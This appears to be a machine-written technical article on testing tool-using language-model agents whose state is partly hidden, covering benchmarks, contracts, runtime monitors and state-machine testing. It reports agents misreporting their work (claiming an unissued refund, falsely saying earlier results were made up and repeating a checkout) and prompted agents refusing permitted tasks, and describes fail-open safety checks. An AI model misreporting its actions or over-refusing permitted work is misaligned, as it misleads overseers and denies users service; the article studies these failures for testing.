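# Testing tool-using language-model agents when their state is only partly observable

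## What the agent, the tester and the grader can each see

A tool-using agent is a language model together with the prompts, memory and program code that let it call functions in other software, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or changing a booking. A chatbot's mistake ends with a wrong answer, but an agent can leave the records wrong even when its answer is good. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, mention an agent that claims to have issued a refund but never called the refund tool.

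Such errors are hard to find because usually nobody can see everything that happens. The agent learns about the database only from what its tools return. The tester may have the chat transcript, a log of tool calls, a copy of the database, or only part of these. Testing under these conditions draws on two older bodies of theory. The mathematics of decisions with hidden states describes what an agent can know when it acts. Model-based testing, a branch of software engineering, uses a simplified state machine both to generate tests and to judge their results.

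### One run, step by step

CRM-Agent-Bench is a set of 555 simulated customer relationship management (CRM) tasks written at the software company Salesforce. In one run, a simulated customer asks an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to move $1,000 between two accounts. The agent calls a tool that reads the paying account's balance, which returns $180. A second tool, which checks whether the transfer can go ahead, rejects it for insufficient funds. The agent tells the customer, who replies that they meant $50. The agent repeats the check with the new amount, gets approval, and calls the tool that executes the transfer. Only this last call changes anything. It reduces the paying account's balance to $130 and returns a transfer number.

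The agent is the system under test. The harness is the code around the language model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The backend is the databases and services behind the tools, which here hold little more than two balances. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The oracle is whatever decides whether the run was correct, and it may be a program, a database comparison, a person or another language model.

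The oracle in CRM-Agent-Bench is mostly program code and applies a list of checks called the task's "contract". For the transfer, the contract requires two calls to the checking tool and then one execution for $50, forbids an execution for $1,000, and specifies both final balances. The run passed. The rejection partway through was not a fault, and the agent handled it well, but a tester who only counted error results would have marked the agent down.

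### The decision process behind the run

The usual formal description is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set it out for language-model agents. It has these parts:

- a hidden state sₜ, everything that is true of the world at step t;
- an action aₜ, which for these agents is a message or a tool call;
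- a transition rule P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the present state and the action;
- an observation rule O(o | s, a), the probability that the agent receives observation o, given the state and the action.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on the route that led there. The agent cannot choose its action by looking at sₜ. It has only its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), and its behaviour is a policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability of each action after that history. (Li and colleagues also put rewards into the history; CRM-Agent-Bench reveals none before the end of a run.)

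In the transfer run, the $180 balance was part of the state from the start but entered the agent's history only with the first tool result. If a second backend held $5,000 in the account instead, the agent's history would be the same with either backend until it checked the balance, and so would its policy. An agent that sends the money before checking would therefore send it with either backend.

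Banerjee and colleagues define the hidden state as the business records, the customer's private instruction, the log of everything so far, and the internal state of the simulator and harness. They include the log because the score under the contract depends on the path as well as the endpoint, and it can be computed from the state alone only if the state includes the path. The score is a product, Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, in which each check that the task declares counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a run that fails any check scores 0.

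The participants in a CRM-Agent-Bench run have quite different views of it:

| | Agent | Simulated customer | Language model judging the replies | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | yes | yes | agent's replies only | yes |
| Tool calls and results | yes | no | no | yes |
| Business records | only through tool results | no | no | final state |
| Customer's private instruction | no | yes | yes | not used |
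| Contract | no | no | criteria for replies only | yes |

The program checks have the widest view of the four, but they receive the records only in their final state. A wrong change that the agent later reversed would appear only in the tool log. Also, only 200 of the 555 contracts set any conditions on the state of the records, and those conditions cover only the fields they name.

### Two kinds of limited sight, three levels of access

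"Partial observability" can refer to what the agent cannot see or to what the tester cannot see. The agent's task includes acting without seeing the backend, and a competent agent looks things up before acting. The tester may not see the backend or the agent's workings, which limits the evidence available, and improving the agent will not remove that limit.

What the agent can see and what the tester can see vary independently. In a simulated benchmark, the tester owns the database and can read every row, while the agent works through a few narrow tools. When a firm buys a finished agent from a supplier, the agent may be able to read customer accounts while the firm's testers have only a chat window. The difference also affects verdicts. An agent that sends $50 without checking the balance may get lucky, and the final balances will look right. To fault the agent, the tester needs the tool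 calls and a rule about what the agent must have learned before sending the money. The tester can write that rule as a precondition in a test model.

Testers have one of three levels of access: the conversation only; the conversation and the tool calls, with their results; or both of these plus the backend. Another run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, illustrates how they differ. A customer's $15.50 purchase should have earned 155 loyalty points. The agent correctly took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded the points and logged the transaction. The customer then pressed for timestamps and identifiers that the tools had never returned. The agent falsely claimed that it had made up its earlier results, and on a later turn it ran the entire checkout again, which brought the loyalty balance to 310.

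A tester who sees only the conversation finds a correct statement about 155 points and, some turns later, a strange retraction. The language model that judged the replies had about the same information. It passed the run and reported no contradiction, which Banerjee and colleagues count as an error of the judge. A tester who also sees the tool calls can find the second checkout, which has its own transaction number. The contract's checks on calls, arguments and order still passed, because the required calls had occurred in the required sequence and the contract didn't forbid a repeat. A single comparison against the backend exposed the duplicate, with 310 points recorded instead of the expected 155. The backend was sufficient here but not strictly necessary, since a stricter check on the tool log would also have caught the duplicate.

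Banerjee and colleagues also found that, across the benchmark, grading four systems on their replies alone put success 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points above the rate under the full contract. Adding a check on which tools the agent had called lowered success by 8 to 9 points (45 to 50 of the 555 tasks), closing most of the gap. These figures probably understate the value of checking the backend records, because nearly two thirds of the tasks have no such check. Also, a failure that would show in both the tool log and the records counts towards the tool check, which comes first.

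The third level is nearly complete in a simulation but seldom in a live system, where a bank or courier may reject a request hours later and record the rejection in a database the tester never reads. Testers have no way to observe some failures.

### What stays hidden inside the agent

None of the three levels shows the agent's full internal state. The agent's context, the full text that the language model receives at a given step, includes instructions and tool descriptions that the harness adds and the chat does not show. Stored memory from earlier sessions can also change the agent's behaviour, so two runs with identical opening messages can start in different states. The computation inside the language model is hidden too. Some suppliers expose a written chain of reasoning, but that is also model output and need not match the computation that produced the action.

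A trace with no forbidden call can be hard to interpret if the tester can't see which tools the model was offered. The reference agent in CRM-Agent-Bench has a router that picks one capability for each customer message and offers the language model only the tools for that capability. Banerjee and colleagues point out that when a trace contains no forbidden call, the model may have declined to make it, failed to act at all, or never been offered the tool. Without a log of the router's choices, a tester has to guess which of these happened, so Banerjee and colleagues record those choices to help tell the cases apart. On the 165 tasks that prohibit something, 91.2% of runs broke no prohibition but only 66.8% met the whole contract, so many runs that did nothing forbidden still failed to do the job.

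### State-machine testing

In model-based testing, the tester first writes a model, which here means a simplified state machine, not a language model. It lists the states of interest and the events that may follow in each. For the transfer task, four states might be enough: nothing checked, amount refused, amount approved, and money moved.

Testers can generate tests from such a model, because every path through it is a candidate test. A search over paths soon finds cases that a tester might not think of, such as an approval for one amount followed by the customer asking for another. Testers can also use the model to judge results. If a trace contains an execution while the model is in "amount refused", no permitted step matches it and the run fails. Specifying what must hold before and after each tool call makes both uses more exact. Somebody also has to translate the model's abstract events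 into dollar amounts for the backend. For example, "refusal" becomes a request for more than the $180 in the account.

A tester can call the functions of ordinary software directly, but an agent chooses its own tool calls. The tester can send messages, set up the starting records and perhaps alter tool results, but the agent may still take a different path on each run.

### The τ-bench family

Many studies of agent testing use τ-bench. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024 and dates the current version, τ³-bench, to 18 March 2026.

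In the basic design, which is still in use, a language model plays a customer with a goal that the agent cannot read. The agent has tools over a database and must follow a written policy on which changes are allowed. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. In the original retail and airline domains, which have 115 and 50 tasks respectively, the agent succeeds only if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and its replies contain the required information, which a program checks by string matching (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

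Comparing final databases takes little work and is repeatable, but it can miss failures. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that in many of the airline and retail tasks the right response is to refuse. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, so an agent that did nothing for no good reason matches it just as well as one that applied the policy.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The agent can read the customer's contract but not the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check whether airplane mode is on. Formally, this is a decision process with two players who each see part of the state. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent all the tools and removed the customer, success rose by around 20 percentage points, though that figure combines the effect of seeing more of the state with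 the effect of not having to guide somebody.

The banking domain of τ³-bench also hides the rules from the agent. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) spread policies and tool descriptions over 698 documents, which the agent must search before it can act. The best system at release solved 25.52% of the tasks on a single attempt. Even when agents were given the relevant documents directly, the best result was 39.69%. Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older domains. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), program code alone grades 96 of the 97 banking tasks.

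Verdicts can be wrong even when a program does the grading. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release corrected older tasks whose expected actions were wrong. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, documents that a banking tool for filing reports silently failed to save them in the original code because the database lacked the table. This did not change scores, because the same code had built the expected database and the report was therefore missing from both of the databases being compared.

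The simulated customer also makes errors. Barres and colleagues found simulator error rates of 40% in retail and 16% in telecom, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, the simulator invented a PIN that was not in its instructions, and the agent, built on Grok 4.6, tried it 18 times before the run timed out.

Agents and simulated customers both behave differently from run to run, so a single success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The τ-bench papers therefore report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs of the same task. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.9, pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

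A benchmark's rate of passing all k attempts is an average over tasks, so it can't be calculated by raising the average success rate to the power k. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench. The cube of that is about 63%, but the model solved 78.20% of the tasks in all three rounds because its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Some results still varied between rounds. Two rounds each had 480 successes, but 30 tasks had different results in the two rounds.

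## Writing the model: states, tool calls and the conditions on them

"Verify the customer before refunding" is clear enough for a human clerk, but a program can't check a run against it until the tester decides whether a failed verification counts, whether the verification must be for the customer receiving the refund, and what else the refund may change. Testers usually write these decisions as preconditions and postconditions.

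### Conditions on a program step

Tony Hoare's 1969 logic for proving programs correct uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}. C is a command, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The statement means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a withdrawal from a bank account:

{balance = b and b ≥ 50} withdraw(50) {balance = b − 50}

If the account holds only $20, P is false and the statement does not cover the result.

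Design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed for everyday programming, uses the same two conditions to divide responsibility. The caller must make sure P is true before the call, and the routine must then make Q true. If P was false, the bug is in the caller, but if P was true and Q is false after the call, the bug is in the routine.

### From conditions to tests

QuickCheck, a testing library first written for the programming language Haskell, generates random inputs and checks whether the results have the properties that the tester has stated. Its developers later extended it to systems that keep records between calls. Alzahrani, Spichkova and Blech (2016), in *Spatio-temporal Models for Formal Analysis and Property-based Testing*, report how John Hughes, one of its inventors, saw the difficulty. The state is in effect an extra input to every call and an extra result of it, but the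 test code can't read it. His answer was to have the tester model the state in simplified form and write three functions for each operation:

- the precondition, pre(s, call), is true if the call may occur in model state s;
- the next-state function, next(s, call, result), gives the model state after the call;
- the postcondition, post(s, call, result), is true if the real system's result is one that the model allows.

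To build a test, the generator starts in the initial model state, picks a random call whose precondition is true, updates the model state and repeats. It then runs the sequence on the real system and checks each result against the model. If an account in the model holds $30 after a deposit of $50 and a withdrawal of $20, but the real system reports $50, the test fails, even though the test code did not read the bank's database. A failed test can mean that either the system or the specification is wrong, and Alzahrani and colleagues leave it to the engineer to decide which.

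Microsoft's Spec Explorer works from a "model program", which defines each action as a method with a precondition (a "requires" clause) and a body that updates the state. The tool finds every action whose precondition holds in the current state, computes the resulting states, and repeats this until it has a graph of the system's permitted behaviour. *Model-Based Testing of Object-Oriented Reactive Systems with Spec Explorer* (Veanes, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) divides the actions into controllable ones, which the tester invokes, and observable ones, which the system produces by itself.

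Veanes and colleagues use the example of a chat server, where sending a message is a controllable action and receiving one is an observable action. The model keeps a queue of messages that one client has sent and another has not yet received. The precondition of "receive" is that the message is at the head of the sender's queue. They point out that no real client could keep a queue of messages it hasn't received. A model can therefore include state that no participant can see, which is useful for representing a payment that is still in transit.

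A system conforms to such a model if it accepts every input the model permits and produces only outputs the model permits. Each test must also end in a state the tester has marked as acceptable, because a server that never answered would otherwise pass.

### When the agent picks the calls

In QuickCheck, the precondition limits which calls the generator produces. If a withdrawal can't exceed the balance, the generator won't produce a $50 withdrawal from a $30 account, and a test that included one would itself contain an error.

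An agent chooses its own tool calls, so the tester can't prevent a premature refund during a run, and wouldn't want to, because the test should find such faults. If the agent makes a call whose precondition is false, that counts as a fault in the agent.

Spec Explorer already distinguishes controllable actions from observable ones. Whatever the tester sends or sets up is controllable. An agent's tool calls are observable, like the delivery of a chat message. If the server delivers "bye" before "hi", the precondition of "receive" is false and the server fails the test.

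The model must also specify acceptable end states, because an agent that refuses every request never breaks a precondition. If a customer is entitled to a refund and has confirmed it, a run that ends without a refund request should fail.

### A refund agent

The following example will recur. An online shop lets an agent handle refunds, and each order qualifies for one refund, in full. The agent has four tools:

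- verify_identity(customer, code) answers "yes" or "no" after comparing the code with the customer's record;
- get_order(order) returns the price and the owner;
- issue_refund(order, amount) sends a refund request to a payment provider and immediately answers "accepted";
- get_refunded_total(order) returns the money that the provider has actually paid back.

"Accepted" means only that the provider has the request. The provider pays or rejects it later, and neither event is a tool call or a tool result. After a rejection the provider usually sends a notice, which the harness adds to the agent's conversation, but the notice can arrive late or not at all. For a $40 order, get_refunded_total returns $0 before any request, while a request is pending and after a rejection. It returns $40 after payment.

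The model records which customer the agent has verified and which refund the customer has confirmed. It also records each order's refund status as none, pending, paid or rejected. A call to issue_refund changes the status from none or rejected to pending. Two hidden events, "pay" and "reject", then change it to paid or rejected.

| Call | State precondition | Evidence precondition | Postcondition | Records that must not change |
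|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | none | the customer has given a code | "yes" exactly when the code matches the record | all |
| get_order | identity verified | a "yes" from verify_identity | result matches the order record | all |
| get_refunded_total | identity verified | a "yes" from verify_identity | result equals the sum paid back | all |
| issue_refund, first request | identity verified; user confirmed order and amount; amount equals price; no earlier refund pending or paid | a "yes" from verify_identity, the price, the user's confirmation, and a refunded total of $0 | "accepted", and one new pending request for this order and amount | refunded total, earlier requests, other orders, customer details |
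| issue_refund, retry | as for a first request | as for a first request, plus a rejection notice for the earlier request | as for a first request | as for a first request |

A state precondition is a condition on the world at the moment of the call, while an evidence precondition is a condition on what the agent has seen or been told so far. The tester needs both because either can hold without the other.

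Suppose the agent has requested a $40 refund, and an hour later the customer complains that nothing has arrived. The agent calls issue_refund again. If the provider rejected the first request without sending a notice, the state precondition holds and the customer will get the right amount. If the first request is still pending, the customer may get $80. The agent saw and did the same things in both cases. A tester who checks only the state precondition will pass the first run and fail the second, but the evidence precondition is unmet in both.

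The agent can also meet every evidence precondition in the table and still break the state precondition, for example if another session requested a refund for the same order ten minutes earlier. The agent verifies the customer, reads the order, sees a refunded total of $0 and gets a confirmation, but a refund is pending and none of the four tools can reveal it. The agent can't prevent this by being more careful. The shop has to give it a tool that lists pending requests, or make issue_refund reject duplicates.

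The last column of the table covers side effects. The condition "this order has a pending refund of $40" is true even if the tool also refunded another order by mistake. In a simulation, the tester can copy the database before and after the call and require that the only difference is one new request. This is harder in a live shop, where other customers' orders keep changing and a payment may go through between the two copies, so the tester has to limit the comparison to this customer's records or to changes that carry the call's transaction number.

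### Who is at fault

The simple version of blame follows design by contract. If a precondition is false, the agent is at fault, and if the postcondition is false after a permitted call, the tool is at fault. With two kinds of precondition there are more cases:

| State precondition | Evidence precondition | Postcondition | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | the tool |
| false | false | any | the agent |
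| true | false | any | the agent, which was lucky |
| false | true | any | an earlier tool result that was wrong or out of date, or a gap in the tool set |

The last row is an exception to the simple version. If verify_identity returned "yes" for a wrong code, the refund that followed was a mistake, but the agent had no way to detect the error.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plans and tool calls, and applies the simple version while the agent is running. Each tool has a contract Cₐ = (Pₐ, Qₐ), where Pₐ is the precondition and Qₐ the postcondition. A monitor blocks any call that breaks Pₐ, and the agent can then try something else. If a result breaks Qₐ, the monitor aborts the run. Soteria's proofs about a plan assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe, so they no longer hold once a postcondition is broken.

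In these contracts, Pₐ covers only the inputs to a call, and Qₐ covers only the inputs and the returned result. A refund tool that returns "accepted" but files two requests would still satisfy its contract. To find that fault, a tester has to compare the backend's state before and after the call.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, in which the specification itself determines whether the agent or the environment is at fault. A contract is a triple (V, φ_A, φ_G), where V is a set of yes-or-no tests on the trace, φ_A is an assumption about the environment and φ_G is a guarantee that the agent must keep. Tests of the agent's calls, arguments and call counts belong to the agent's part of V. Tests of tool results, user input and permissions belong to the environment's part, and φ_A may use only the environment's tests.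 A session satisfies the contract if φ_A → φ_G is true, so the agent is not at fault for breaking its guarantee when the assumption is false.

For refunds, Xiao and colleagues suggest the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and the guarantee that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If the service supplies invalid authorisation, the checker reports a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent. A person still has to read the trace to find out which part of the environment broke the assumption, because the environment includes the customer and any other agents as well as the tools.

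The specification is a third possible source of error. He et al. had a language model draft Soteria's rules and then validated them by hand, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. They still had to correct wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones while auditing their results.

### Rules about order

Some rules concern the sequence of calls. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Adapted from an example by Xiao and colleagues, the rule that an identity check must come before any refund is:

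(¬issue_refund U verify_identity) ∨ G ¬issue_refund

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The rule requires that either no refund occurs until an identity check has occurred, or no refund occurs at all. The second half covers runs in which the agent rightly refunds nothing. The trace get_order, verify_identity, issue_refund satisfies the rule. The trace get_order, issue_refund, verify_identity breaks it at the second call, and no later call can repair it. Both traces contain the same calls, so checking each call on its own can't distinguish them.

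A rule that requires something to happen later, such as "Every refund must be followed by a confirmation to the customer", can't fail while the session is still open, since the agent may yet do what it requires. ContrAgent keeps such a contract active and fails it only if the session ends before the required action happens.

The formula above is also weaker than it looks. A "no" from verify_identity satisfies it, as does a check on some other customer, and a single check covers every later refund in the session. Soteria's rules avoid some of this by comparing the arguments and results of individual calls. In the same style, the shop's rule for the refund amount would be:

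∀c: issue_refund. ∃c′: get_order. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.order = c.order ∧ c′.result ⇝ c.amount

For every refund c there must be an order lookup c′ that came earlier (≺), concerned the same order, and returned data from which the refund amount derives (⇝). This formal rule is an evidence precondition, because an agent that takes the amount from the customer's message breaks it even if the amount is correct.

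### Where a rule can live

A rule about refunds can be a sentence in the prompt, a check in program code, or a limit on what the agent can do. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these levels prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound. If the prompt tells the agent to refund no more than the price, the rule fails whenever the language model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's text instead. If the harness compares the refund with the price before it runs the call, the rule fails only when that check has a bug. If issue_refund takes no amount and always refunds the price on record, the agent can't choose a wrong amount.

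Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. Their contracts for these calls specify what the program must check before it sends a request, what the request must contain, and what the program must check before it acts on the reply. Code or a missing capability enforced 78% of the systems' constraints. Among constraints on the request itself, 67% appeared only in the prompt, including limits on list length that a program could easily check.

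To find missing constraints, they had one language-model agent describe the purpose of each call and another derive the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code. Of the call sites, 82% had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every constraint derived this way. Where a constraint required a missing capability, the systems had built one in only 25% of cases and had used an ordinary code check in another 40%.

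The standard is partly a matter of judgement. Human reviewers checked all the constraints, but other analysts might have chosen different ones. Weng and colleagues found 1,697 gaps, most of them harmless, and 114 that contributed to a possible exploit. Those 114 came from 60 underlying faults, of which the researchers could trigger 38. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and left no other exploit possible in 23.

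A tool call can pass a safety check even when the check fails. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a language model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The surrounding code allows the call if the reply is empty, the reply can't be parsed, or the request fails. Five of the code's six exit paths allow the call. A tester who tried only well-formed replies would miss these failure cases.

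Xiao and colleagues compared prompted and enforced rules directly, on 280 customer-service tasks from SOPBench, with an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some tasks asked for things that the rules permitted and others for things that they forbade:

| Rules | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% |
| in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| a second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
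| ContrAgent checks each call | 90% | 98% |

Prompting worked mostly by making the agent refuse too much. On tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of what it was allowed to do. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work. Both models are old, and a stronger one would probably follow prompted rules better, but how much better is unknown.

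Soteria's results support the same conclusion. On 207 tasks with four language models, He and colleagues report no rule violations, compared with at least five for every alternative on each benchmark. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the monitor blocks the violations that the score counts. The rise in completed tasks is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the τ² retail tasks with Soteria, compared with 46.5% under the best alternative, though part of that gain comes from the plan that Soteria gives the agent.

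A rule stated only in the prompt needs repeated runs to test, while a rule checked in code can have ordinary software tests, which should include empty replies and timeouts. If the harness blocks calls, the tester should also log the attempts, since an agent may try a forbidden refund in every run without any refund appearing in the database.

### An experiment with permissive tools

Checks before a call matter most when the tool accepts any input. In the airline domain of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even when the written policy forbids it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that 78% of its agent's failures in this domain produced no tool error but left the database in the wrong final state.

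Four added checks read the proposed call and the current database but change nothing. Three are state preconditions: the reservation must be eligible for cancellation, a baggage change must match the customer's allowance, and the number of passengers must stay the same. The fourth is an evidence precondition, which blocks a change to any record that the agent hasn't read in the session. When a check rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can try again.

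For an agent built on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, success over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. The agent's pass^5 rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, none of them part of the correct solution. It was particularly useful in a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation, because it relies on the database rather than the customer's claims. The baggage check wrongly blocked 40 of the 42 calls it stopped, so preconditions need testing like any other program.

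The check for unread records had 20 wrong blocks out of 90, but this figure is harder to interpret. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as wrong if the reference solution contained the same change. An agent that makes the right change without reading the record has still broken an evidence precondition, which can't be detected by comparing its changes with a reference. Some of these 20 blocks may therefore have been correct, because the agent had only guessed the right change.

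The study has other limits. In the retail domain, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, a similar set of checks changed success from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop that is within the noise and partly due to a bug in one check. The evidence of a benefit therefore comes from a single domain. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks, and their replication used new seeds on those same tasks. They didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, and the explanation given with each rejection may account for part of the gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran this only once and the confidence interval for the gain nearly reaches zero.

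Blocking a bad tool call doesn't mean the agent will find a good one. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

Their checks also let a call through if the check itself crashes. That is defensible in an experiment designed to avoid false blocks, but Weng and colleagues criticise the same pattern in Gemini CLI. A tester who uses such a check as an oracle should record a crash as "no verdict", not as a pass.

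### How coarse a model can be

Every model leaves out some detail, because one that tracked every field of every record would be as complicated as the shop's own software. This becomes a problem when the model merges situations that the rules treat differently. Two situations can safely share a model state if every possible continuation would get the same verdict in both.

The chat server's model, for example, stores the text of the waiting messages in order. A coarser model might store only the number of waiting messages, and it would still catch a server that delivered a message nobody had sent. But "hi" and "bye" would be the same in that model, so a server that swapped them would pass.

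In the refund example, "pending" and "rejected" must be separate states, even though get_refunded_total returns $0 in both, because the agent may make a second request after a rejection but not while the first is pending. If they are merged into one "not yet paid" state that allows a second request, the tests miss double refunds. If the merged state forbids a second request, the tests fail agents that retry correctly. A state that records only "a customer has been verified" causes a similar problem when the agent verifies one customer and refunds another.

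Soteria has this kind of blind spot when it checks plans, because it gives all calls to the same tool one label. Each value is labelled only with the name of the tool it came from. Suppose a plan looks up a $40 order and a $90 order, then refunds $90 for the $40 order. This plan would pass the earlier rule about refund amounts, because the amount came from an order lookup and the plan looked up the $40 order. Giving each call its own label would catch the mix-up, as would a rule that the refund must equal the price of the order being refunded.

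A model can also be too coarse because it lacks a rule. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs known to be unsafe, and their contracts caught about 75% of them. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. For τ²-bench they wrote 37 rules and left out any that needed facts from the database. Such rules can check whether the agent looked up an order before refunding it, but not whether the order was eligible for a refund.

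Too much detail also causes problems. A separate state for every amount from $0.01 upwards would make the model enormous, and the refund rule needs only "equal to the price" and "not equal to the price". To avoid this, ContrAgent keeps call counts and totals in variables outside the state machine. A model can also be too strict about the sequence of calls. The agent may check the refunded total before or after it reads the order, so a model that permits only one sequence will report faults that don't exist.

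"Pending" and "rejected" therefore have to remain separate states, although all four tools may return the same results in both. A tester following a trace through the model sometimes won't know which state the order is in, and has to allow for both when judging the run.

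## Judging a run when some events are hidden

File synchronizers such as Dropbox pose the same problem. They keep copies of a file identical on several computers, and most of the work happens in the background, on servers that an outsider can't inspect. In *Mysteries of Dropbox*, Hughes, Pierce and colleagues (2016) tested three of these services. They recorded what they could see and failed a run only if no sequence of hidden events could explain those observations.

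### Explaining what the tester saw

One test of a file synchronizer ran it on a laptop and several virtual machines, using QuickCheck to generate random reads and writes of a single file. The harness recorded the machine and the value found for each read, and the new and replaced values for each write. It recorded the replaced value because a machine that overwrites "a" must already have received "a".

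The synchronizer's actions don't appear in this record. Hughes and colleagues represented them with two hidden events: UP, in which a machine sends its copy to the server, and DOWN, in which a machine receives the server's copy. An explanation is the recorded sequence with UPs and DOWNs inserted so that the model permits every step. The run passes if at least one explanation exists.

The model's state consists of:

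- the value on the server;
- the set of values saved in conflict files, which the synchronizer creates when two machines change the file without having seen each other's change;
- for each machine, the value of its own copy;
- for each machine, whether it is fresh (no newer value is waiting on the server) or stale;
- for each machine, whether it is clean or dirty (it has a change that it hasn't uploaded).

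UP can occur only on a dirty machine, and it makes that machine clean. If the machine was fresh, its value replaces the server's and every other machine becomes stale. If the machine was stale, another machine's change reached the server first, so the stale machine's value is added to the conflict set instead. DOWN can occur only on a stale, clean machine. It copies the server's value to the machine and makes the machine fresh.

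Suppose machine 1 writes "a" to a new file, machine 2 overwrites "a" with "b", and machine 1 then reads "b". The tester can explain this run by inserting an upload from machine 1 and a download to machine 2 between the writes, then an upload from machine 2 and a download to machine 1 before the read. If a conflict file containing "a" also appeared at the end, no hidden uploads and downloads could explain it, because machine 2 had seen "a" before replacing it. The run would then fail, even though the tester never observed an upload.

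### Waiting for the system to settle

This test alone would miss many faults, because an upload could always be pending. If one machine holds "a" and another holds "b" an hour later, the difference is still consistent with the model, since the upload may not have happened yet.

Hughes and colleagues therefore added an operation called STABILIZE, which waits for synchronization to finish. Afterwards every machine should hold the same value and the same conflict files, and the model must be able to reach a state in which all machines are fresh and clean. In practice, the harness waits until the copies agree and the local Dropbox programs report that they are up to date. The server may still hold unsent data, so if the result would fail the test, the harness keeps waiting and retrying for up to 30 seconds. After that it records a failed stabilization, which the model never permits.

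Slow runs fail if the time limit is too short, but too long a limit makes testing impractical, because a faulty system may never settle and QuickCheck reruns each failing test many times to find a shorter version.

### Faults in the model and faults in the software

The earliest failures exposed mistakes in the model. When two machines independently wrote "a", the model required a conflict file, but Dropbox didn't create one. Hughes and colleagues considered this sensible and changed the UP event so that identical values don't conflict. They then added deletion and found that if one machine deletes a file while another writes to it, Dropbox keeps the write and silently discards the deletion. They accepted this behavior too and changed the model again.

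Such decisions are a matter of judgement, and a tester who always sided with the software would end up with a model that could never fail it. Hughes and colleagues stopped making exceptions when the behaviour looked unintended:

- Dropbox could briefly delete a newly created file.
- It could bring back a deleted file permanently, even when only one machine was making changes.
- It could lose data. If a machine overwrote a file just after the file arrived, Dropbox sometimes failed to upload the new value, and a later write on another machine replaced it without creating a conflict file.

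The file's return has no explanation, because no other machine had written anything that a download could bring back. The lost upload can be explained until the time limit expires, so only the failure to stabilize exposed it.

Dropbox's engineers reproduced the file and data problems and said they were developing fixes. They believed no data loss had occurred outside the laboratory, because the loss required a local edit within the same second as the remote change and a new file exactly the same size as the old one.

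ownCloud, an open-source synchronizer, could lose changes too. Its source code showed why: the program looked for changes by comparing a file's length and its modification time, which the file system recorded only to the second. It could also delete newly created directories, which Hughes and colleagues discovered when their own test preparation stopped working. Google Drive behaved as the model required.

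Many of these faults depended on timing, so the generated tests included random pauses of up to a second. Hughes and colleagues ran each test three times, or twenty times when shortening a failing test, and counted a test as failed if any run failed.

### Carrying forward the possible states

A program doesn't need to list every explanation. It can keep the set of states that the system might be in and update it after each observation:

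1. Start with a set S that contains only the initial state.
2. Add every state that hidden events can reach from a state in S, and repeat until there is nothing new to add.
3. Take the next observed event. Discard the states in which its precondition is false and apply its effect to the others. The results form the new S.
4. If S is empty, fail the run. Otherwise return to step 2 until the trace ends.

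In symbols, if H*(S) is the set after step 2 and o is the next observation, the new set is

S′ = { next(s, o) : s ∈ H*(S) and pre(s, o) is true }.

S holds the end states of all explanations of the trace so far, so it becomes empty exactly when no explanation is left. To see an explanation, a tester can have the program record which earlier state each new state came from.

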